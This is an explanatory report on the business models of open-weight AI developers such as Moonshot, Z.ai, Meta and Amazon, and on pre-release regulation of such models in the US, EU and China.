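Z.ai's gross profit covered 9% of its research spending in 2025 and 12% in the first half of 2026. At the 2026 margin, it would have needed about eight and a half times as much revenue to pay for research alone. Until the company makes a profit, investors are paying for most of its research. Analysts expect revenue of 5 billion yuan for 2026 and an adjusted profit by 2028, according to a J.P. Morgan note cited in Mo and Baptista's Reuters article, *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows (updated)*. Reaching the 2026 figure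 would require about 4 billion yuan in the second half, which is plausible because Z.ai was already taking in about 0.9 billion a month in August.

### The developer's own service

Most customers pay for an open model because they can't easily run the free copy. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Even the smallest official version of Amazon's Ergo needs at least four or eight of the newest data-centre chips, depending on the type, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). A customer without such hardware can pay either the developer or another host to run the model, so the developer has to beat other hosts on price, speed or convenience.

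Z.ai did well at selling access to its models while computing power was scarce. When it published its 2025 results, more than 242,000 developers were paying for its coding subscription. It raised the subscription price by 30% in February 2026, and by March it was charging 83% more for individual requests than at the end of 2025. Demand still exceeded what its machines could serve.

Z.ai also says that its cost of producing a token fell by 80% between the start of 2026 and late August. If prices hadn't changed, that would have raised its online margin from 18.9% to about 84%, but the margin averaged only 24.6% in the first half of the year. Some of the savings probably came after June, and customers got some through cheaper models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's gross margin on Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, is 85%, according to *Дар всему человечеству* (2026), ИноСМИ's Russian translation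 of a *South China Morning Post* report.

A developer can avoid competition from hosts for a while by selling access before it publishes the weights. Moonshot did this for eleven or twelve days with each of its two Kimi K3 models. At annual revenue of $1 billion, the whole company takes in about $33 million in twelve days. Even if a launch doubled its sales, the extra money would pay for only part of a large training run. Moonshot also couldn't serve all the demand. It had to pause new sign-ups after K3's launch, according to the newsletter Interconnected.

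Early access may be worth more as advertising than as a source of revenue. Before announcing GLM-5.3-Flash, Z.ai offered it under the codename Ox-Alpha on OpenRouter and the coding tool OpenCode. It processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days and became the most used model on both. But developers often offer test models for free, so this usage shows strong demand but not what people would have paid.

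MiniMax, another Hong Kong-listed developer, depends less on selling access to its models. In its listing prospectus, it reported revenue of $53.4 million for the first nine months of 2025, about 71% of it from its consumer apps, such as the chat app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo. Most people who use an app don't care whether they could download the model behind it. But MiniMax has to compete with every other maker of entertainment apps.

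### Training models for customers

A company may want a model adapted to its code or procedures. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning through a service called Tinker, which it launched in October 2025. The customer supplies the data and writes the program that controls the training, and Thinking Machines runs the training on its own computers. Tinker leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that modify the model's behaviour. Many customers can therefore share one copy of a large model, which keeps the cost down.

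Customers pay because this kind of training is hard to do well and needs expensive chips. Menlo Ventures' survey found that the share of AI developers who train models further rose from 6% in 2025 to 10% in 2026. Of those developers, 91% relied on outside partners, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Yicai Global reports that the legal start-up Harvey and the agent company Genspark are building their own models from Chinese open ones.

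But the partner doesn't have to be the model's developer. Tinker offers open models from other companies, and the coding company Cursor used Fireworks to help train a Chinese open model. As Tunguz notes, Thinking Machines released Inkling under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence. Any competitor may therefore sell fine-tuning for it. Publishing Inkling may bring in customers who try the model and then want to adapt it, but Thinking Machines earns from them only if Tinker is better or cheaper than the alternatives. Tinker could also survive without Inkling, as long as others kept publishing good models.

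### Contracts with companies and governments

Some customers want to run a model on their own machines and will pay someone to install and maintain it. The French company Mistral has built much of its business on such customers. In April 2025, the shipping company CMA CGM agreed to spend €100 million with Mistral over five years. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement to use its models on infrastructure under French control. Organisations like these could download an open model for free, but they want a supplier to adapt it to their work and take responsibility when it fails. Many European buyers also want a supplier that is neither American nor Chinese.

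Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in February 2026 that the company's annualised revenue was above $400 million. The figure includes revenue from closed models, which Mistral sells alongside its open ones, so it doesn't show how much openness contributes.

The weakness of installing models for customers is that each new customer needs more engineers, whereas a new user of an online service mostly needs more computing. Z.ai's gross margin on installed models was 66.0% in 2024, compared with 3.3% on its online service. It fell to 48.8% in 2025, which the company attributed to putting more resources into meeting customers' needs. Z.ai then deliberately scaled back the installation business, and revenue from it in the first half of 2026 was less than a quarter of the total for 2025.

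Reflection AI also hopes to sell to large companies and governments. It raised $2 billion in October 2025, in a round led by Nvidia, a year before it introduced Beam, its first large open model. Investors funded Beam, and it is too early to say whether revenue from customers will cover their investment.

### Keeping the best model closed

A developer can release one model openly and charge for access to a better, closed one. The free model makes the company better known and helps programmers get used to its tools. Some users will later need a more capable model and may pay for the closed one.

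Meta adopted this arrangement in October 2026, when it launched the closed Muse Wonder and published the weights of Muse Spark Open three days later. But Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, argues that Meta makes no money directly from either, because it has no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell Muse Wonder. He also expects the open model to be good enough for many of the buyers Meta needs.

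A developer's free model has to be good enough to attract users without replacing its paid one, and a rival's better open model can draw those users away. In Amazon's comparison, Muse Spark Open scored more than 21 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro on DeepSWE and more than 30 points below it on Amazon's private coding tasks. A programmer who wants an open model would probably choose Kimi and might never consider Meta's paid model, Muse Wonder. These scores cover only coding, and Muse Spark Open may compare better at other work.

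Alibaba is better placed because it can sell its closed models on its own cloud. Interconnected reports that Alibaba has offered the most advanced version of Qwen only on that cloud. But customers who don't use Alibaba's cloud have less reason to choose Qwen if its best version isn't open. In Menlo's survey, Qwen received only 3% of American companies' spending on open models, compared with 61% for Kimi, 15% for DeepSeek, 11% for Z.ai's GLM and 7% for Meta's Llama. Distrust of Alibaba or the quality of its open models could also explain Qwen's small share.

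Alibaba may be changing its approach. Reuters reported on August 7 that the company was preparing a licence for Qwen3.8 Max that would ask major commercial users to share some of their revenue, according to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT (2026). Alibaba was still discussing the percentage.

### Licences that charge large users

People often call a model free even when its licence requires some companies to pay. Early licence conditions mostly restricted giant competitors or gave the developer publicity. Newer ones are meant to recover money from companies that host the model.

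The table compares five sets of terms. The limits for Llama appear in a Hacker News thread started by satvikpendem, those for K2 in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, and those for K3 on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face model page, *Kimi-K3*.

| Licence | Large hosts | Companies selling products built on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Need Meta's permission above 700 million monthly users | Same user limit, and must show "Built with Llama" |
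| Kimi K2 | Same terms as other products | Must show "Kimi K2" above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Kimi K3 | Need a separate agreement above $20 million in revenue over 12 months | Must show "Kimi K3" above the same limits as for K2 |
| Amazon Ergo | Need a separate agreement above $20 million in revenue over 12 months | No extra condition |
| Apache 2.0 (Inkling) | No extra condition | No extra condition |

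Llama's user limit affects only a few of the world's largest technology companies. It is based on users in the month before the model's release, so a start-up that passes 700 million users later doesn't need to ask Meta for permission. Meta could use the limit to keep Llama from its main rivals, but was never likely to earn much money from it.

K3's limit is much lower and applies to the revenue of the whole corporate group. A phone company that earned $1 billion from calls and $100,000 from hosting models would have to sign an agreement. The same rule covers companies that sell fine-tuning. A service that only passes requests to other hosts, as OpenRouter does, needs no agreement, and neither does a company that uses K3 only internally. Ergo's limit works in much the same way, KIberblick reports, but Amazon doesn't require anyone to display the model's name.

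Neither licence sets a price. According to ИноСМИ, Reuters reported in August that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of what large cloud companies earn from services using K3. Amazon began offering K3 in September and added Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in October. The Chinese outlet Star Market Daily reported that Z.ai would receive a share of the revenue from GLM-5.3 based on how much customers use it.

A revenue share also limits how far competition can push prices down. In the earlier example, competition could push the price down to the running cost of $0.50 per million tokens. If hosts owe the developer a share s of their revenue, the lowest price they can charge without losing money is

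running cost ÷ (1 − s)

If the developer takes 30% of revenue, a host that spends $0.50 to serve a million tokens must charge about $0.71 ($0.50 ÷ 0.7) to break even. It pays the developer $0.21 and keeps $0.50. The developer would also earn $0.21 by serving the tokens itself at the same price and running cost, so it no longer matters to the developer which company serves the customer. Recovering a $500 million training cost at $0.21 per million tokens would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens, but tokens served by other hosts would count towards the total.

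The prices of K3 fit this explanation. On the day Moonshot published the weights, seven hosts were offering the model on OpenRouter, and most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 for input and $15 for output (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). With GLM-5.3-Flash, by contrast, some hosts soon undercut Z.ai. The comparison is imperfect because K3 is nearly nine times as large and fewer companies can run it, and one day is too short to tell whether hosts will undercut Moonshot.

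A revenue share could matter a great deal to DeepSeek, which charges hosts nothing. According to ИноСМИ, DeepSeek's 8% share of customers' spending refers only to sales through OpenRouter. If DeepSeek also collected 30% of the remaining 92%, it would receive about 36% in total. That assumes hosts wouldn't raise their prices or switch to another model, though some probably would.

Other open models limit how much a developer can charge. A host that dislikes Moonshot's terms can promote DeepSeek instead, and customers will accept the change if the two models are about equally good. Revenue sharing works best for a model that is clearly ahead, and an open model may keep that lead for only a few months.

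MiniMax went further with M2.7, whose licence keeps the model free for personal, non-profit and academic use, but not for ordinary commercial use. BestHub links the trend towards stricter terms to Chinese cloud companies that began selling cheap coding subscriptions based on open models. A licence like MiniMax's protects more revenue but discourages start-ups that might have made the model popular.

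None of the licences that restrict hosts meets the usual definition of open source, which doesn't allow a developer to charge particular kinds of users. Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" instead. Lambert and Florian Brand, who discussed Ergo on Lambert's podcast in December, noted that revenue-sharing licences were becoming common. Lambert said developers needed to say whether the arrangement was working for them.

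### Can a developer enforce its licence?

A developer can easily detect large hosts, because they advertise the models they offer. Internal use is hard to detect, but K3's and Ergo's host rules don't apply to it. A company that fine-tunes a model and sells it under another name is harder to identify, because customers see only the new name.

In March 2026, users found that Cursor's Composer 2 was a further-trained version of Kimi K2.5, which Cursor hadn't mentioned at launch. Moonshot then said that Cursor was using the model through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership, and the dispute ended quickly. The connection became public because someone noticed a model name that Cursor had failed to hide, so a more careful company might have avoided discovery.

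Unclear licence wording causes further trouble. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's licence mailing list, Duan (2025) asked whether Kimi K2's display rule would apply to someone who used the model only to clean data for training another model. He also asked what counted as a derivative work, and how to count monthly users when the licence lets people pass their rights on to others. K3's licence defines hosting in detail but still doesn't define a derivative work.

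A developer also needs a legal basis for its claim. Courts haven't settled whether copyright protects weights, which an automatic calculation produces. If it doesn't, the developer has to argue that downloading the model created a contract, and someone who got a copy from a third party may never have agreed to one. A separate agreement signed by the host removes much of this uncertainty.

Suing abroad is harder still. K3's licence doesn't specify a governing law or court, and it gives Moonshot no right to inspect a host's accounts. To pursue an American host, Moonshot would probably have to sue in the United States, where the parties might first argue about which country's law applied. That is possible if the host is a large company with property and customers there, but hardly worth attempting against a small host in a country where Moonshot has no lawyers. Ergo's licence doesn't specify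 a law or court either, though under its terms customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain contract with an Amazon company in Luxembourg.

Moonshot could also put pressure on hosts by refusing to certify any company that had cheated on the last Kimi model, because hosts want to offer the next one as soon as it comes out. K3's licence also exempts customers who use the model through a certified partner, which gives customers a reason to choose one.

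Separate agreements can also include conditions that aren't in the public licence. Databricks, an American data company that offers Kimi models, forbids its customers to use the models or their output to build anything that competes with Kimi. K3's public licence has no such rule. It isn't clear from Databricks' terms who asked for the rule, but Moonshot would have good reason to. The rule doesn't bind people who download the weights directly, so it protects Moonshot only from customers of hosts that have signed such an agreement.

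These agreements also expose Moonshot to political risk. When an American host could download a Chinese model, it had no business relationship with the developer. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that it is unclear whether courts would let the government ban that kind of use. Interconnected points out that the government could much more easily prohibit a contract with Moonshot, for example by putting the company on a sanctions list. American hosts would then lose the right to sell K3, and Moonshot would lose its share of their revenue.

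### Sponsors that profit from something else

Some companies publish models because a good free model increases sales of another product. For example, Nvidia can sell more chips when more people run open models. If, to use invented figures, training a model costs Nvidia $500 million and the company keeps 60% of each additional dollar of chip sales, it breaks even once the model has led to about $830 million in extra chip sales, even if the model itself earns nothing.

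Nvidia allows other companies to host its Nemotron models commercially, which makes sense because it benefits no matter which host buys its chips. Amazon benefits mainly when customers use its own cloud, so Ergo's licence requires large competing hosts to negotiate. A sponsor's licence can therefore show fairly clearly how the sponsor expects to earn its money back.

Amazon sells Ergo on Bedrock, its service for renting models, at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. It is also testing a faster version on its own Trainium chips. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that this version produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with more than 400 for the standard one. Anyone can download the weights, but only Amazon's customers can use those chips. Amazon says customers asked for open weights because they want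 control over their AI.

Amazon also earns money from other companies' models, so it can gain from a shift to open models even if customers don't choose Ergo. Its technology chief, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) in July that customers were moving between cheaper open models and larger, more expensive ones. Having its own open model also strengthens Amazon's position in negotiations with Moonshot or Z.ai over their share.

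DeepSeek grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its early models. DeepSeek therefore did not need to make a quick profit, which probably made it easier to publish its models without charging the companies that host them.

Governments and charities usually fund open models for research or to reduce dependence on foreign companies. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and published it in September 2025. Mozilla notes that they released the weights, the training data and the code. In the United States, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, develops the fully open OLMo models. In August 2025, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to an Ai2 project to build open models for science.

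These projects publish much more than companies do, partly because they have no sales to protect, but their budgets are small by comparison. Z.ai spent about $317 million on research in six months, twice the whole Ai2 award. Public funding at this level can support excellent research models and could produce a national model for uses that companies neglect, but it can't pay for a model that keeps up with Kimi or Claude.

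### When a sponsor changes its mind

If a sponsor's interests change, users may find that its next model is closed, as happened with Meta. In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company could afford to publish Llama because selling access to models wasn't its business. He also said that outsiders would improve the tools around Llama and that Meta wouldn't have to depend on a rival's model. A year later, after Llama 4 had disappointed many users, he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it published. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model.

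Meta published no leading general-purpose model between Llama 4 in April 2025 and Muse Spark Open in October 2026. Companies that had built on Llama could keep using it, and it was still the most used Western open model in Menlo's September 2026 survey. But the best open models improved quickly during those 18 months, and a company that wanted a current open model had to switch to another developer, most often a Chinese one.

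Meta resumed publishing open models in October, but it may not have gone back to its old policy. It could stop again if Muse Wonder sold well or the company decided to cut costs. Customers have no contract that obliges Meta to publish the next model.

Amazon has changed direction even faster. In July 2026 it shut its laboratory for advanced AI and laid off staff, and many people assumed it would stop developing its own large models. A little over four months later it released Ergo, which surprised Lambert and Brand. A customer who plans to use Ergo for five years should consider how likely Amazon is to release a second version.

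Nvidia's interest looks steadier because chips are its main business, but it depends on people using Nvidia chips to run open models. Z.ai served the heavy early demand for GLM-5.3-Flash entirely on Chinese chips, and Amazon is promoting Ergo on Trainium. If open models increasingly run on other companies' chips, Nvidia will have less reason to pay for them.

Public funders can also withdraw support when governments revise their budgets and priorities. Full publication limits the damage from losing a funder, because another university can use the data and code to continue the work if it finds the money for another training run.

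### What happens to the income if the weights stay private

Most of these businesses don't depend on publishing the weights. Some would even earn more without it, at least for each customer they kept.

| Source of income | If the developer withholds the weights |
|---|---|
| Own online service | Continues, with no other host selling the same model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Continues |
| Installed models | Continues under private contracts, but every copy could leak |
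| Selling a better closed model | Continues, with less free publicity |
| Share of hosts' revenue | Continues only with hosts that the developer trusts with the weights |
| A sponsor's cloud sales | Continues on the sponsor's own cloud |
| A sponsor's chip sales | Mostly lost, because fewer companies run the model |
| Grants for open research | Lost if the grant requires publication |

Because Moonshot is short of chips, it needs other companies to run Kimi. It could supply the weights privately to a few large cloud providers, much as Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, and still collect a share of the revenue. But customers who want to run Kimi on their own machines would have to choose another model.

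Releasing weights can also help an unknown company get noticed. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to open later ones, according to Interconnected. K3 reached the front page of the *New York Times*. Moonshot could now sell a closed model more easily because it is better known, but a new developer would still have trouble attracting interest in one.

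Withholding a dangerous model is therefore most affordable for developers with their own cloud, such as Amazon and Alibaba, or with large income from another business, such as Meta. For a company like Moonshot or Z.ai, whose customers and investors expect open weights, a long delay could cost much more than the sales of one model. Revenue sharing doesn't remove the pressure to release, because hosts pay the developer nothing until they have the weights.

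## Rules that apply before a model is published

Developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai gain from publishing quickly and would bear little of the harm from an attack that used their models. Governments can correct for this, but they have to do most of that work before release because nobody can recall published weights.

### What a government can require

The table lists the main requirements, from the mildest to the strictest, with liability for later harm at the end.

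| Requirement | What the developer has to do | What changes when nobody can recall the model |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the government about the model and its release date | Defenders need the warning weeks before the release |
| Safety plan | Publish its rules for tests and safeguards, and follow them | Promises to monitor users cover only the developer's own service |
| Testing | Test the model, or let officials or outside experts do so | Testers have to examine a version without refusals, because users can make one |
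| Licence | Wait for permission to publish | Officials can't correct a mistake by withdrawing the licence |
| Liability | Pay for harm after it happens | The developer can't stop further harm, and victims may be unable to show which model an attacker used |

A test only provides information unless officials can stop a release because of the result, in which case it works as a licence. Much of the argument about testing open models is about whether officials should have that power.

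### The American executive order

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024, but the Commerce Department saw no need for restrictions at that time (Fortune, 2024). The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, had found too little evidence to justify them, according to SAN's *White House says no need to restrict “open-source” artificial intelligence*. The agency advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed. That was reasonable advice for the models of 2024, but the first clear evidence of danger may come from a model that is already public.

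Later policies also favoured published weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of some closed models but excluded models with public weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan included a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*.

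By 2026 the US government wanted access to some models before their public release. In May it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

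The order told agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model is covered and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The developer and the government jointly choose those partners, who get access so that they can use the model to protect critical infrastructure.

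All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had asked for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in form, but points out that it includes classified tests and a government-run review period.

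The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, but two of its features suit closed models better. First, the 30 days come before the trusted partners get access, and the order sets no minimum time between their access and public release. For an open model, defenders can use that time to find and repair flaws before attackers get a copy. Second, the test covers only cyber skills, so it would miss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

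Other parts of the order could help defenders no matter which model an attacker uses. The order created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools.

### The unpublished framework and its exemption

On August 4, 2026, officials showed AI companies the framework that the order had called for. It defined a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework excluded open models and was not meant to restrict them after release. The White House did not plan to publish it, and people briefed on it said it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that the framework covered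 only American models.

The exemption probably reflects competition with China, according to TechCentral.ie. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration wants more American open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of competition from Chinese models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). All three are outsiders' interpretations, though they fit the 2025 action plan.

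Chinese developers were never likely to take part. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that a system of voluntary cooperation before release was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. That explains why the framework does little about Chinese models, but not why it leaves out American ones. Meta could easily have given officials 30 days with Muse Spark 1.2, since its weights were released more than nine weeks after the plan to make them public was announced.

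Some critics thought the exemption was too generous. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that it could help Chinese open-source companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, noted that it left out the models that worried Washington most. But some smaller and open-source developers feared that the exemption would harm them, because customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Both effects are possible, because a review can delay a closed model's release and also make the model more attractive to customers.

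The secrecy drew criticism from both left and right. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the process a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted a civilian agency to run it in public. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that officials might need to classify the tests, but saw no good reason to hide how the programme worked. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so the developers couldn't check what the exemption covered or how long it might last.

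Officials told companies at the August meeting that they might later add open models, which were exempt, to the framework, Mitchell reported. A week later, PYMNTS (2026), in *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in the Risk File*, relayed a WIRED report that the government would include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. The framework was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed the question of which models it covered as unanswered. Meta published Muse Spark Open two days later.

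### The September Accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the White House Accord. The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump described the agreement as "morally binding", and its text left open the possibility of turning these steps into law.

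In early December the companies agreed to hire auditors and form safety teams by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The Accord applies to companies rather than types of model, so it could cover open releases that the August framework leaves out. An auditor at Meta could ask, for example, whether anyone had trained Muse Spark Open to be as dangerous as possible before its release. But none of the announced commitments mentions weights, and a company could satisfy an auditor with controls that work only on its own service. Several important American developers of open models also did not sign the Accord: Amazon (Ergo), Thinking Machines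 (Inkling) and Reflection AI (Beam).

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of both open and closed models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, copying or modification, which includes publishing the weights.

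Covered developers must publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and report their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

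The law sets no test that a model must pass. A developer could publish a dangerous model legally if it followed its own framework and described the risks truthfully. Open developers are also less likely to reach the revenue limit for the heavier duties, because they tend to earn less. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was about $106 million, so in 2026 it would have been exempt from those duties even if GLM-5.3 had been above the computing threshold.

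New York's legislature went further in June 2025 by passing the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For a developer of open models, this would have been a legal threshold for release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version drops that prohibition and resembles California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither state requires developers to get permission before releasing an open model.

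### Bills in Congress

Several bills in Congress would go further than the state laws. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying their most advanced systems. A company that deployed one without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. Publishing a model's weights would count as deployment because it puts the model outside the developer's custody.

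AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* describes proposals to license only low-risk frontier models for open release, and argues that they would make it a crime to upload, or even download, any other frontier model. The newer, bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of advanced AI in a civilian-led federal framework, according to Nolan. That would address the complaint about secrecy, but it doesn't settle how strictly the agency would treat public weights.

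In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could wait for evidence from real use before going to court over a closed model, but they would have to prove their case against an open model before it was uploaded, when the evidence is weakest. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

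Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Reason reported in November that the bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Because the bill would restrict building these models, a company couldn't comply by keeping the weights private.

An American licensing law might also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts have treated source code as speech because programmers use it to express ideas to one another. The argument is weaker for weights, since nobody can learn an idea by reading a trillion numbers. But a rule that also stopped researchers from publishing their methods would be harder to defend.

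### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules for open models. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They are exempt if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model under a free and open-source licence. They still need a copyright policy and have to publish a summary of their training data.

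Many open-weight models probably don't qualify as free and open-source. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence isn't free and open-source if it limits use above a certain number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The licences for Kimi K3 and Amazon's Ergo probably wouldn't qualify because they require large hosts to sign an agreement. Inkling's Apache 2.0 licence should qualify.

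The exemption doesn't apply at all to a model with "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer doesn't need permission to publish such a model, but must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

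A common estimate of training computing is

6 × active weights × training tokens

Active weights are the ones the model uses for each token. In many large models, they are a small share of the total. The table applies the formula to the developers' published figures.

| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Estimated calculations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
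| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

DeepSeek built R1, the model that surprised the industry in January 2025, on DeepSeek-V3. By this estimate, V3 used about a third of the computing that triggers the European rules, and about half as much as Apertus, a much weaker Swiss research model. Llama 3.1, released six months before R1, was above the threshold. The threshold is therefore a better measure of what a model cost to train than of how dangerous it is. The Commission can designate a model that used less computing as a systemic risk, but it would first have to recognize the danger. California's threshold is ten times higher, and none of the four models reaches it.

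The rules also apply to foreign developers that offer their models in Europe, including through a public download site. A developer can exclude Europe in its licence, as Meta did for the Llama 4 models that process images. If the exclusion is clear, a company that builds the model into a European product takes on the developer's duties.

Someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the change is large. The guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes far less computing. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the longest fine-tuning attack used about 300 million tokens on models trained on 550 billion, or roughly 1/1,800 of the original computing. Someone who publishes a model altered to refuse nothing would therefore have none of a developer's duties under the act, though criminal law or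 the rules for AI products might still apply.

The original developer therefore has to consider in advance what others might do. Under the voluntary code for advanced models, safeguards should withstand fine-tuning attacks as well as clever prompts. No known safeguard does this reliably on a large open model. A developer that signed the code and found a serious danger in its model would struggle to justify releasing it openly, even though the act does not prohibit open release.

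The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2, 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge them by. Models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Z.ai's 2025 revenue is only about $3 million, so its maximum fine would be €15 million. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but for an open model this would mostly affect hosts and download sites.

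### China

China has strict rules for AI services but few for published weights. Its main regulation, the Interim Measures for generative AI, took effect in August 2023. If a chatbot offered to the Chinese public could influence public opinion, the company offering it has to assess its safety and register it with the authorities. The measures don't apply to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, and they don't require a separate licence to publish weights.

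DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all run public services, so officials can examine their models. But the assessment mostly concerns the content a service generates. The technical standard that companies follow lists 31 risks, including discrimination, privacy violations and content that threatens state power. A company can show that its chatbot refuses forbidden questions without measuring how well a copy fine-tuned by someone else could break into a network.

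The Chinese government has good reasons to allow open releases. Published models spread Chinese technology abroad, give Chinese manufacturers AI they can adapt, and let companies with few chips reach users through foreign hosts. In its August 2025 AI Plus plan, the State Council called for support for open-source communities and projects with international influence.

There are some signs of caution in China. The country's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, warns that criminals could use open models to train harmful ones. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, but presented the delay as its own decision. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, Rugaber and colleagues reported. The channel could help after an attack, but it doesn't commit either country to delay a release.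 Beijing could limit publication quickly, since the leading developers need its approval to offer their services at home.

### Liability for later harm

A government could make developers pay for the harm they cause instead of deciding which models are safe. A developer that expected to pay would have a reason to test carefully and to delay release when that was worthwhile.

In the earlier invented example, a four-month delay avoided $300 million in expected harm by making a $50 billion disaster 0.6 percentage points less likely. A developer that had to pay for the whole disaster would take the full $300 million into account. But a developer with only $5 billion can't lose more than that, so the delay saves it just 0.6% of $5 billion, or $30 million. The law could require insurance, as American law does for nuclear power stations, but insurers would struggle to price a disaster that has never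 happened.

Victims would also have to show which model the attacker had used, and developers of open models have no records of private use. Even if the attacker confessed, a court would have to decide how to divide the blame among the developer, the person who removed the safeguards and the attacker. These difficulties give open developers an unintended advantage over closed ones, whose records can prove that their model was used in an attack.

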